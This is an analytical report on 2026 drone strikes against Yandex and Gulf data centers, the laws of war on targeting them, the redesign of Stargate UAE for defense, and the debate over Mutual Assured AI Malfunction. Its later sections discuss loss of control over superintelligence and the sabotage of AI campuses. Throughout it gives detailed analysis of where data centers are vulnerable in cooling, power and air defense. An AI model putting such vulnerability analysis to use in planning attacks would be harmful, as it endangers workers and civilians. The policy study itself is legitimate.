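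In October, Yandex confirmed that its Sasovo and Vladimir data centers had stopped operating and that Sasovo was seriously damaged. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* inferred from the size of the fire that the two supercomputers at Sasovo were unlikely to have survived. T-invariant, a Russian opposition outlet, claimed that all three supercomputers were out of action. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), T-invariant said that the outside air used to cool the servers had carried soot into the racks and caused short circuits. T-invariant estimated that cleaning could take up to six months and replacing damaged chips could take years.

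In late October, Yandex said that the three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had already moved them to new sites, where it was setting them up again. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) noted that the company gave no restart date.

Yandex's account is the better evidence because the company has access to the machines. But Yandex has a reason to reassure customers and investors, and nobody independent appears to have checked its claim. T-invariant's explanation is plausible because Yandex uses outside air for cooling. Both accounts could be partly true if the machines needed cleaning but few new parts. Either way, the two Sasovo machines were out of use for more than two weeks.

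Other damage may also have slowed training. A Yandex executive told Forbes in September that an automatic system switches some servers between answering users' requests by day and training models at night. A company with this arrangement that loses several sites will probably give its remaining servers to paying users first, so training may slow even if the supercomputers survive.

A US developer might also be able to save the chips from a damaged building, but it would have a much harder time finding a place to run them. Chervonenkis, the largest of the three machines, has about 1,500 chips by the same calculation. One Abilene building has room for up to 50,000 chips and draws about 100 MW of IT power.

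### Replacing chips under sanctions

Sanctions would have made it very hard for Yandex to replace any destroyed chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to Russia, and Yandex has been unable to upgrade its supercomputers. One of them, Chervonenkis, fell from 19th place on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 2021 to 101st in June 2026. Russian companies can still get some chips through unofficial channels, but at high prices and in uncertain quantities.

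Even ordinary servers are scarce. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites a source for the newspaper Kommersant who expected deliveries to take up to six months. Others in the industry thought it nearly impossible to obtain large volumes before the end of 2026. The delay is due partly to worldwide demand for servers, not only to sanctions.

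Money was probably a smaller obstacle. In 2021, Sergei Abramov of the Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that Chervonenkis might have cost $7 million to $10 million, according to Vedomosti's *Россия поднялась на девятую строчку в мировом рейтинге суперкомпьютеров* (2021). Even if the true cost was several times higher, Yandex could have bought a replacement if a supplier had been allowed to sell it one.

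By contrast, a US developer can legally buy the newest chips, rent computing from several cloud companies, and move staff and software to another campus. It could replace 1,200 H100-equivalents with a small part of its normal orders, but a building like those at Abilene would be much harder to replace because of its cost and the queue for new chips.

### When is a data center a lawful target?

Under the law of armed conflict, a data center is either a civilian object, which nobody may deliberately attack, or a military objective. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions treats it as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

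Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains how these conditions apply to data centers. The threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low, but the contribution must be real. A contract between the owner and a military is not enough, because the particular building must serve the military or be intended to. The advantage must also be concrete rather than speculative. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

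According to the same analysis, a data center can become a target if it is updating or running a model for military operations, or if the military plans to use the data center for this. Having once trained a model that a military now uses is not enough. A campus that trained a general-purpose model and then moved on to other civilian work would therefore remain protected. An attacker would find it hard to know whether a campus was doing military or civilian work, since the two look much the same from outside.

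Many campuses will have both civilian and military users. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a military objective, and that an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count it. Under both views, the attacker must consider harm to people in and around the building and take feasible precautions to limit it.

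Suppose a tenth of a campus's chips run military software and the rest train a commercial model. In the US view, the campus is a lawful target as long as the expected harm to people and other property is not excessive. In the ICRC's view, the attacker must also weigh the loss of the civilian part and, if feasible, disable only the military part.

Proportionality might protect a training campus less than a cloud data center. Outages count in the calculation if they lead to deaths, injuries or physical damage, such as when a hospital loses its records, but few people depend from minute to minute on a model that is still in training. Concentrating computing power on one campus also makes an attack more valuable. An attacker gains little by destroying a data center if the military using it can move its work to another, but a job that needs most of a campus may have no other site that can run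 it.

Experts disagree about whether the recent strikes were lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes the Iranian strikes as likely war crimes, while Just Security's analysis calls them unlawful if the data centers had no military use and stresses that it is not publicly known whether they had any. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, told Politico that the strikes on Russian data centers probably violated humanitarian law. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in humanitarian law, set out the two conditions without giving a verdict. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* also reports his view that hosting bots or propaganda accounts would not by itself make a data center a lawful target.

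Ukraine's public explanation mixed military aims with retaliation. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, which relays the Politico article, reports that the strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications. It adds that a senior official said Ukraine also wanted to show Russia that two could play this game. Zelensky said that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion" and that he could not share all the details. Retaliation is not a legal justification, because the protocol, which binds both countries, also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would therefore need to show that each site met the two conditions.

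The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies Russia's defense industry. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* said it was unclear whether the attackers were aiming at the factory, the data center or both. If the factory was the target and a lawful one, the damage to the data center would be judged under the rule of proportionality. Drones hit two more Yandex sites within days, so Ukraine was probably targeting the data centers.

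### How Ukraine and Russia responded

Ukraine decided on September 25 to better protect its data centers, and its digital minister later told Reuters that the country was moving digital infrastructure underground. Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents a Ukrainian internet exchange, said providers can limit the damage by duplicating equipment and spreading it across several places, including abroad, but many cannot afford to.

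In August, before the Yandex strikes, President Vladimir Putin gave the state power to take over critical infrastructure that it judged poorly protected against drones, Free Press Journal reported. After the strikes, some operators began improving defenses around their external engineering equipment and are expected to pass the cost on to customers. Russian companies also discussed building data centers in countries that Moscow considers friendly.

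Yandex removed its data centers in four Russian regions from its online maps. This probably gives them little protection, because such large buildings are visible in satellite images and Yandex announced in 2021 which towns housed its supercomputers.

On November 2, Putin signed a decree requiring all commercial data-center operators to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for a "white list" of online services that should stay available during internet shutdowns and attacks on data centers. The reserve could keep a limited set of priority services running, but it is far too small to replace three of five major sites. A developer whose training run was not on the list would not benefit and would have to give up a tenth of any capacity it operated commercially.

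## The redesign of Stargate UAE under threat of attack

When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026, the United Arab Emirates was building a far larger AI campus near Abu Dhabi. Iran has since named that campus as a potential target, and Emirati officials are reconsidering its design. Most public information about the new design comes from anonymous sources, and much of the design is still undecided.

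### The original plan

US President Donald Trump attended the unveiling of the project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The planned 5-gigawatt (GW) campus, with a first phase of 1 GW, would be the largest such project outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). It was to cover about 10 square miles (26 square kilometers). The country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls G42, which leads the project. In return for advanced US chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers.

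G42 is building the first phase, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank at a cost of $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates the cost at $37.9 billion for 1,000 MW of IT power, and The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* cites an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, including servers.

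Epoch AI expects the first phase to have about 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice as many as the full Abilene campus. It could train very large models, but its announced uses are mostly inference. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said it will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models.

### Iran's threat and the revised plan

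In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of what they said was the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location, which had not been public, to Reuters. The site is near an air base that hosts US troops and came under attack during the war. A campus there could be hit by strikes that miss the base as well as by deliberate ones.

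Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after Iran's first attacks. On September 11, Reuters cited four people familiar with the matter as saying that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase was expected to go ahead at the original site with some added protection, and the other 4 GW would probably be built elsewhere. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan or how the changes would affect cost and timing. Some later articles, including Clubic's *Guerre en Iran*, describe the network as already decided.

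G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. OpenAI said it was making "good progress" on infrastructure. Neither company denied that the later phases might move.

Moving the later phases would be much easier now than after construction. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) noted in late October that everything beyond the first phase was still only planned. It also reported a new warning from Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the IRGC, that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the conflict resumed. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that an Iranian warning that month also covered the subsea cables that serve data centers.

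### OpenAI's lease and the state of construction

OpenAI had still not signed a lease by mid-September, and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to The Wall Street Journal. Emirati and US officials had presented OpenAI as the first tenant and said it planned to take 20 percent of the campus's eventual capacity, or 1 GW, which equals the entire first phase. OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper, so it is unclear whether the threat of attack caused the delay.

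OpenAI is still doing business in the UAE. On November 2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was at a conference in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements involving OpenAI or Emirati partners, according to Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026). Under one of them, the state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models on computers in the UAE. Another commits OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary to five years of cooperation. None was a lease for the campus. OpenAI was also seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state investors, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them whatever it thinks of the site. ExxonMobil and Chevron had canceled their executives' trips to the conference for security reasons.

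Epoch AI's entry, last updated on November 23, lists no computing in operation at Stargate UAE. Epoch AI projects that the first two buildings, with 200 MW, will start up in December 2026 and that the site will reach 1 GW in January 2028. These dates are uncertain because its latest satellite image is from November 2025, before the war, and so can't show the war's effects on construction or any added protection.

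### Interceptors and jamming

Three of Reuters' sources said the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Unlike changes to the data center itself, interceptors protect everything within their range, including transformers, cooling equipment and neighboring buildings.

However, no air defense stops everything. A hypothetical system that stops 95 percent of drones, with each interception independent, would stop every drone in a group of 20 only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). If it stopped 99 percent, it would stop the whole group 82 percent of the time. The UAE faced more than 2,800 Iranian drones and missiles during the war, by The Wall Street Journal's count, and two AWS buildings took direct hits. Debris from an interception can also start a fire.

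Jamming interferes with the radio and satellite signals that many drones use for control or navigation. It uses no ammunition, so it is cheap to repeat, but it does not stop missiles or drones that can navigate without those signals. It can also disrupt nearby aircraft and phones, as well as the satellite time signals that data centers and power grids often use, so a site with jammers needs reliable clocks of its own.

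The cost of air defense continues after construction. The operator has to pay crews, replace used interceptors and compete for new ones with cities, airports and military bases. Spreading the project across several sites would add to the cost, because a short-range system at one site cannot protect another. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that air defenses and reinforced buildings may not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones.

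### Blast-resistant concrete and duplicate equipment

Blast-resistant concrete is most useful against near misses like the one in Bahrain, where stronger walls might have kept the blast and fragments away from AWS's servers. Concrete offers less protection against a direct hit by a large missile. It also leaves coolers and generators exposed, because they need open air.

Strong internal walls could confine fire and water to one part of a building. This would address one of the main problems at AWS, where firefighting spread the damage. The walls would cost little compared with the chips. Epoch AI's figures imply about $3.8 billion for each 100 MW building in the first phase, so even $100 million of extra concrete would add less than 3 percent.

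Backup power and cooling can keep undamaged servers running when a shared system is lost, whether to an attack or an ordinary breakdown. To survive an attack or a large fire, the backup has to be far enough from the main system that one event is unlikely to disable both, and it needs separate cables and pipes.

The National reports that two Emirati companies, Taqa and Ewec, are building a 1 GW gas-fired plant for data centers with $980 million of financing. A spare plant at that price would add about 2.6 percent to Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first phase, excluding fuel and staff. An idle day at the completed first phase would cost about $21 million by the five-year method used earlier for Abilene, so the spare plant would pay for itself if it prevented 47 idle days over its lifetime. AWS's outage in the Gulf has lasted far longer than that, but it involved damage to buildings, which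 a spare power plant would not have fixed.

The UAE has to plan for long outages caused by an enemy, so Microsoft's reasons for leaving out backup power in Atlanta do not apply. The campus's backup systems will also depend on infrastructure outside it. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) that protection has to extend to substations, cable routes and subsea links.

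### What a buried 100 MW hall needs on the surface

Rock and soil protect servers from drones, fragments and many missiles. Buried servers still need power and cooling, and cooling is the harder of the two to put underground.

A hall with 100 MW of IT power is about the size of one building at Abilene. If its pumps, chillers and other equipment need another 30 MW, a reasonable allowance for a hot climate, the site needs 130 MW of electricity and has to remove nearly as much heat.

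Getting the electricity underground is fairly easy. At 132,000 volts, 130 MW requires a current of about 600 amps, which one buried cable circuit can carry, and a second circuit could take a different route. But both circuits start at substations and depend on power plants and transmission lines elsewhere. Backup generators could run on diesel stored underground, burning about 800,000 liters a day, but they need an air supply and an exhaust outlet.

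Heat takes up much more room. If the cooling water warms by 10°C as it passes through the hall, removing 100 MW takes about 2.4 cubic meters of water per second, which needs pipes roughly a meter wide. On the surface, the site can release the heat in either of two main ways:

- **Air cooling.** If the outside air also warms by 10°C, fans have to move about 12,000 cubic meters of it every second, nearly five Olympic swimming pools. At an air speed of 3 meters per second, the coolers need an opening of about 4,000 square meters, more than half a soccer field.
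- **Evaporation.** The equipment can be smaller, but it uses about 4.7 million liters of water a day. In the UAE, much of this would probably come from desalination plants, which are another outside system that can fail.

Underground water tanks can replace the surface equipment only briefly. Absorbing the servers' heat for five minutes, long enough to save a checkpoint and shut down safely, would take about 720 cubic meters of water with the same 10°C rise. An hour would take about 8,600 cubic meters, or three and a half Olympic pools, and a day of normal operation would take more than 80 pools.

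A buried hall can therefore still shut down if its surface equipment fails, but it is much less likely to lose its chips. This matters a great deal at Stargate UAE because replacement chips are limited. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42 or Oracle can buy about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the site. Replacing the chips in one destroyed building as large as those at Abilene could use half of that annual allowance, unless the US government approved more. Coolers and pumps are much easier to replace, particularly if the owner keeps spares.

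### From Jerusalem to a gigawatt

Underground data centers already exist. Oracle opened one in Jerusalem in 2021, about 50 meters below ground, with about 460,000 square feet of space. That is nearly as large as one of Abilene's eight buildings, which have about 4 million square feet in total.

Oracle built the Jerusalem site for cloud services, so a training hall with similar floor space could use much more power. At a training campus's 140 kilowatts per rack, 100 MW of computing fits into about 700 racks. A training hall could be smaller than Oracle's data center and still be much harder to cool.

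A gigawatt would take about ten 100 MW halls. If each had as much floor space as the Jerusalem site and ceilings 6 meters high, builders would have to dig out about 2.6 million cubic meters, roughly the volume of the Great Pyramid of Giza. This is possible but would be slow and expensive. The surface equipment would grow in proportion, and would have to move about 120,000 cubic meters of air per second or use 47 million liters of water a day. The site would be easy to see from above, and the chips would still depend on the surface equipment.

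Reuters' sources said that UAE officials are considering building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Most of the country is flat desert, but it has mountains in the north and northeast. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the managers of Dubai's airport relocation are also considering underground construction.

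Burying data makes more sense than burying a whole training cluster. A checkpoint fits on a few drives that produce almost no heat, so an owner could keep a copy in a small bunker for a tiny fraction of the cost of burying the chips that trained it.

### War-risk insurance

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners who want that protection have to buy a separate war-risk or political-violence policy. These policies typically pay for physical damage from military action up to a fixed limit, and some also cover income lost during repairs. When the danger grows, insurers can raise the price or refuse to renew, and some policies let them cancel at short notice, so a data center may lose its coverage when an attack is more likely.

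The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the cost of insuring data centers in the Gulf has risen, which it sees as a sign that the region will remain risky even after the war. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* treats insurance for very large projects as an open question that companies must answer before building.

Insurance could be a large expense because AI chips are so valuable. An annual premium of 1 percent of the completed first phase's value would be $379 million. Writing off that phase over five years costs about $7.6 billion a year, so a 1 percent premium would add 5 percent to that cost and a 10 percent premium would add 50 percent. If the chance of losing the whole phase were 1 in 100 each year, an insurer charging 1 percent would roughly break even before its own expenses.

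Dispersal would reduce the largest loss from a single strike, which should make each site easier to insure. It would do less to reduce total losses, because one war could damage several sites within weeks. Even with a full insurance payout, an owner would lose time waiting for replacement chips and might need a new export license.

### The dispute over building in the Gulf

In May 2025, before the war, an article in Foreign Policy argued that unlimited chip exports to the Gulf would leave a vital technology in the hands of autocratic governments with growing ties to China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) instead recommended that the United States keep working with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centers, with safeguards to preserve the American lead in computing power.

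The war added the risk of physical attack. According to The Wall Street Journal, companies would be putting facilities worth billions of dollars within 200 miles of Iran. Aaron Bartnick, a White House technology official under President Biden, told the newspaper that the war had "flipped a lot of that math on its head". Brookings points out that an agreement with the host country cannot guarantee a site's safety, and that the United States might have to make new military commitments to defend the computing it placed there. Host governments could also use their control over the sites as leverage in a dispute with Washington. According to CSIS, Gulf governments are asking whether their close ties to the United States protected them or made them targets.

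The main argument for continuing to build is electricity. The National reports that about 2,300 GW of projects are waiting for grid connections in the United States, where a new campus can wait years for power. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. American public opposition is another reason to build abroad. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area.

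Some companies evidently think the risk is worth taking. Microsoft is building a 200 MW data center in Abu Dhabi. Amazon and Microsoft both said in August that they would still open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and the investment company Brookfield is going ahead with a $20 billion partnership in Qatar. Strengthening a Gulf project may be cheaper and faster than starting again somewhere less favorable. The Middle East Institute's *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* also argues that some people do know how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory.

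Washington has its own reasons to continue. A 2026 article in Foreign Policy argues that the United States wants to keep the Gulf in an American-led AI system and limit Chinese influence there. The article predicts that future AI deals will come with security guarantees and defense cooperation.

A head start could outweigh a considerable risk of attack. Suppose a Gulf campus could open two years before an American one but faced a 10 percent chance each year of an attack that idled it for a year. Over five years, the expected loss would be about half a year of computing, much less than the two years gained. The chance of attack would have to reach 40 percent a year to cancel out the head start. This estimate leaves out the cost of destroyed chips and the danger to staff, which both strengthen the case against the Gulf.

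The UAE probably does not offer such a large head start. Brookings says the United States has one of the fastest times to power in the world, despite its grid problems, and US developers can use on-site gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Stargate UAE's first two buildings will take about 18 months from land clearing to operation if they meet Epoch AI's projected date, compared with 16 months for the first building at Abilene. Dispersal would further reduce any advantage because each new site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling.

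The case for building in the Gulf is stronger for inference than for training. Users in the region get faster responses from nearby computers, and some customers need to keep their data in the country. Training can be done wherever power is available and the risk is acceptable. A company could serve Gulf customers from several smaller sites in the region and train its largest models elsewhere. OpenAI's November agreements would fit that arrangement, but the company has not said it plans this.

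## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening their data centers

A much-discussed proposal would have governments keep the largest AI projects easy to attack, unlike the UAE's plans, which would make its AI campus harder to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* set out the proposal in March 2025 and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if a state tried to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage the attempt.

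The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But MAIM relies on acting before a rival's project succeeds rather than retaliating afterward. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to US action against Iran's nuclear program in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's David Abecassis, writing for himself, cites an earlier version of the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in 2023 for an international ban on frontier AI development, with participating countries willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" from the air. MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty, although its proponents think agreed inspections would make it more stable.

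### The argument in five premises

Superintelligence, in this debate, means AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the most plausible path to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and build their own successors. Their argument has five premises:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival in either case.
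2. Rivals can detect such a project in time to act.
3. They can stop it or set it back badly, through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers.
4. They would do this even at the risk of war.
5. The state behind the project knows all this and would rather hold back or negotiate than lose the project or fight.

Every premise of the proposal except the danger of superintelligence depends, directly or indirectly, on how data centers are built. Detecting a project in time is much easier if it needs campuses too large to hide, and stopping it is realistic only if those campuses are few and fragile. Attacking a handful of sites is also a smaller step toward war than attacking hundreds, and a government has less reason to hold back if it expects its project to survive an attack.

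Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier AI projects are currently fragile because their hardware costs billions of dollars and fills data centers that are too large, and give off too much heat, to bury easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They are partly right about burial, since even a buried hall needs coolers on the surface, but an attacker who could reach only the coolers would probably cause a much shorter outage than one who could reach the hall.

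In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims about the United States and China and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected this, would attack US AI projects and delay them by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 percent.

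Better-protected campuses would lower both of the 60 percent figures. Halving both would reduce the result to about 6 percent. Delaney's estimate may also understate how well deterrence could work. His second claim requires actual attacks, so it would be false if the threat alone made the United States hold back, even though MAIM would have succeeded.

### Remote campuses that stay vulnerable

The original paper predicts that states will threaten each other's AI projects and recommends keeping those projects vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, criticize the original paper for not clearly separating the prediction from the recommendation. Only the recommendation bears on how to build a campus.

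The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025) that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centers in rural areas, where an attack could avoid civilian casualties. Delaney lists a similar policy for supporters of MAIM. His version would also separate the sites from critical military and civilian infrastructure to reduce the risk that an attack escalates.

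Distance from a city is not enough to limit the consequences of an attack. Stargate UAE is near an air base that hosts US troops, so the United States could mistake an attack on the campus for an attack on the base. A remote campus may also share a substation or gas pipeline with a town. The attack on Yandex's Vladimir data center disrupted the local power supply. On-site generation would help protect a campus's neighbors from such disruption, provided the generators did not depend on the neighbors' gas supply.

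Building data centers in remote places makes an attack on them less harmful but also more likely. A threat to attack is easier to believe if few people would die, so it deters more effectively. If deterrence fails, the attacker has one less reason to hold back, and workers at the campus are still in danger.

MAIM also affects how much protection a campus should have. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They argue that if a state hardened its project anyway and refused inspections, others could treat this as confirmation of hostile intentions. An unsigned comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests further that states might agree to keep their computing centralized, and that a state could threaten to attack a project that tried to build a large underground data center.

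Hardening and dispersing data centers both reduce the damage a rival can threaten, and protecting them against hackers can have a similar effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity.

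This advice conflicts with the ordinary reasons for protecting a campus. A building left vulnerable to a superpower that fears superintelligence would also be vulnerable to Iran, to terrorists and often to storms and fires. A spare transformer shortens an outage whatever caused the damage, so even routine engineering weakens the deterrent slightly.

Protecting a data center can also make rivals suspicious of its purpose. The UAE is considering underground facilities because Iranian drones hit data centers on its territory, but a rival that suspected a secret superintelligence project could mistake the excavation for evidence of one. Governments could agree to permit measures such as internal fire walls, spare transformers and off-site checkpoints while limiting or inspecting large underground campuses. They would still have to decide how much protection to allow a country with a hostile neighbor.

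### Whether rivals could see the decisive moment

Arnold argues that governments could easily misjudge a rival's progress. They can track chips, computing power and data centers, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to observe. Senior US officials said they were surprised by R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and had developed for much less than comparable US models cost. Research spread across many laboratories is also hard to follow, and a rival could mistake spying meant to monitor its project for an attempt to steal it.

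The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack without cause. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and lose its only chance to act. Each side would know that the other faced the same choice, so each would have a reason to strike first.

Abecassis's MIRI essay adds that progress toward automated AI research is gradual, which makes it hard to say when a project has crossed the red line that would trigger an attack. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training it, so even they cannot always predict what it will be able to do. Inspections would help, but he finds the argument for them circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack to obtain inspections and would need inspections to know when an attack was justified.

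Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. US generals have said that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. A state could start with minor sabotage as a warning and become more explicit through talks.

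This reply addresses the problem of vague thresholds better than the problem of detection. A rival can see a campus as large as the one in Abilene from space and estimate its power, but it cannot see whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or running automated AI research. Abecassis suggests an earlier red line, such as one based on how much computing is concentrated in data centers. That would be much easier to check, but it would delay some benefits of AI. A limit below the size of existing campuses would also require their owners to shut part of them down.

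### Whether a strike would cause enough delay

The 2026 strikes support the premise that data centers are fragile. AWS had not restored full service in its Gulf regions after 198 days, and Yandex's cloud took 42 days to return to normal even with reserve sites. The AWS outage was longer than both the six-month delay that Delaney requires and the roughly six months that Wildeford and Delaney estimate China trailed the United States in AI between 2022 and 2025. An outage that long could erase a similar lead if the whole project depended on the damaged site.

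In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at the research organization RAND, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM count far fewer targets because they focus on the largest projects. Both counts are reasonable, since few campuses can train the largest models but many data centers can do smaller parts of the work.

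If a developer with five equal campuses lost one for 198 days, it would lose about 11 percent of a year's computing. A particular model could be delayed much longer if it needed the lost campus, or much less if the developer moved it to another campus and postponed less important work.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a determined state. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but kept going. He acknowledges that the exercises are weak evidence because he has seen few of them and their outcomes were invented.

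Even a long delay might not deter a government. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that halting a program leaves a state about as badly off as being attacked, since it loses the program either way. A state might as well continue and hope to succeed.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a rival is certain to attack. Let *p* be the chance that the attack stops the project, *V* the value of success to the state running it, and *C* the extra cost to that state if the attack stops the project. If holding back is worth nothing, continuing is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*. The state should therefore hold back only if

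*C* > *V* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If the state loses nothing when an attack stops its project (*C* is zero), it should continue however likely it is to fail. Suppose its leaders value success at $10 trillion, an invented figure that is low for world dominance. If the attack has a 90 percent chance of stopping the project, deterrence requires *C* to exceed $1.1 trillion, about 36 times the cost of the Abilene campus. If the chance is 99 percent, *C* must exceed about $101 billion, just over three times the cost of the campus.

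A threat to destroy data centers can deter on its own only if the attack is very likely to succeed. Otherwise the attacker has to threaten much wider damage. Abecassis calls this a shift from deterrence by denial, which makes a project likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm to outweigh the benefits of success. Deterrence by punishment, in Abecassis's account, carries a higher risk of war.

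Deterrence may work better than the calculation suggests. Leaders may refuse a gamble that is likely to cost them a huge investment, even if its average payoff is good. They may also gain a lot by holding back, particularly if the rival agrees to slow down too. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM would be useful even against a state that kept going, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and would reveal its intentions.

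### Copied models and spare computing

An attack on a campus would not necessarily destroy the model being trained there. Abecassis notes in a MIRI essay that developers can return to a version saved before the sabotage, and Wildeford and Delaney add that developers can move training to another facility and rebuild the damaged one. Keeping a checkpoint off-site costs little and would preserve the work done so far.

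Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this objection directly, but their claim about hardware suggests a reply. A copied checkpoint is of little use for further training without enough chips, and chips are much harder to replace than a checkpoint. Attacks on the few sites that can run the largest training runs could therefore slow progress even if every saved copy survived.

This reply works better before a model is finished than afterward. Using a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so its owner could run copies in ordinary cloud data centers. Spare cloud capacity might not be enough for an intelligence recursion, though, if it needed a very large number of AI systems working at once.

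### The danger of escalation

Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and may start a war over an ambiguous sign. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation could also deter sabotage. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. So China might rather risk US dominance than nuclear war.

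Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar US threats as evidence that vague warnings can work. But if those threats work, they also discourage China from carrying out the cyberattacks that MAIM relies on.

Defenders of MAIM answer the charge of escalation mainly by arguing that the race for superintelligence creates the danger with or without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frightened governments will be tempted to attack anyway, and that agreed warnings, inspections and a gradual sequence of responses make a sudden war less likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default. It says that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's AI projects and enough ability to sabotage them, and that states could increase both.

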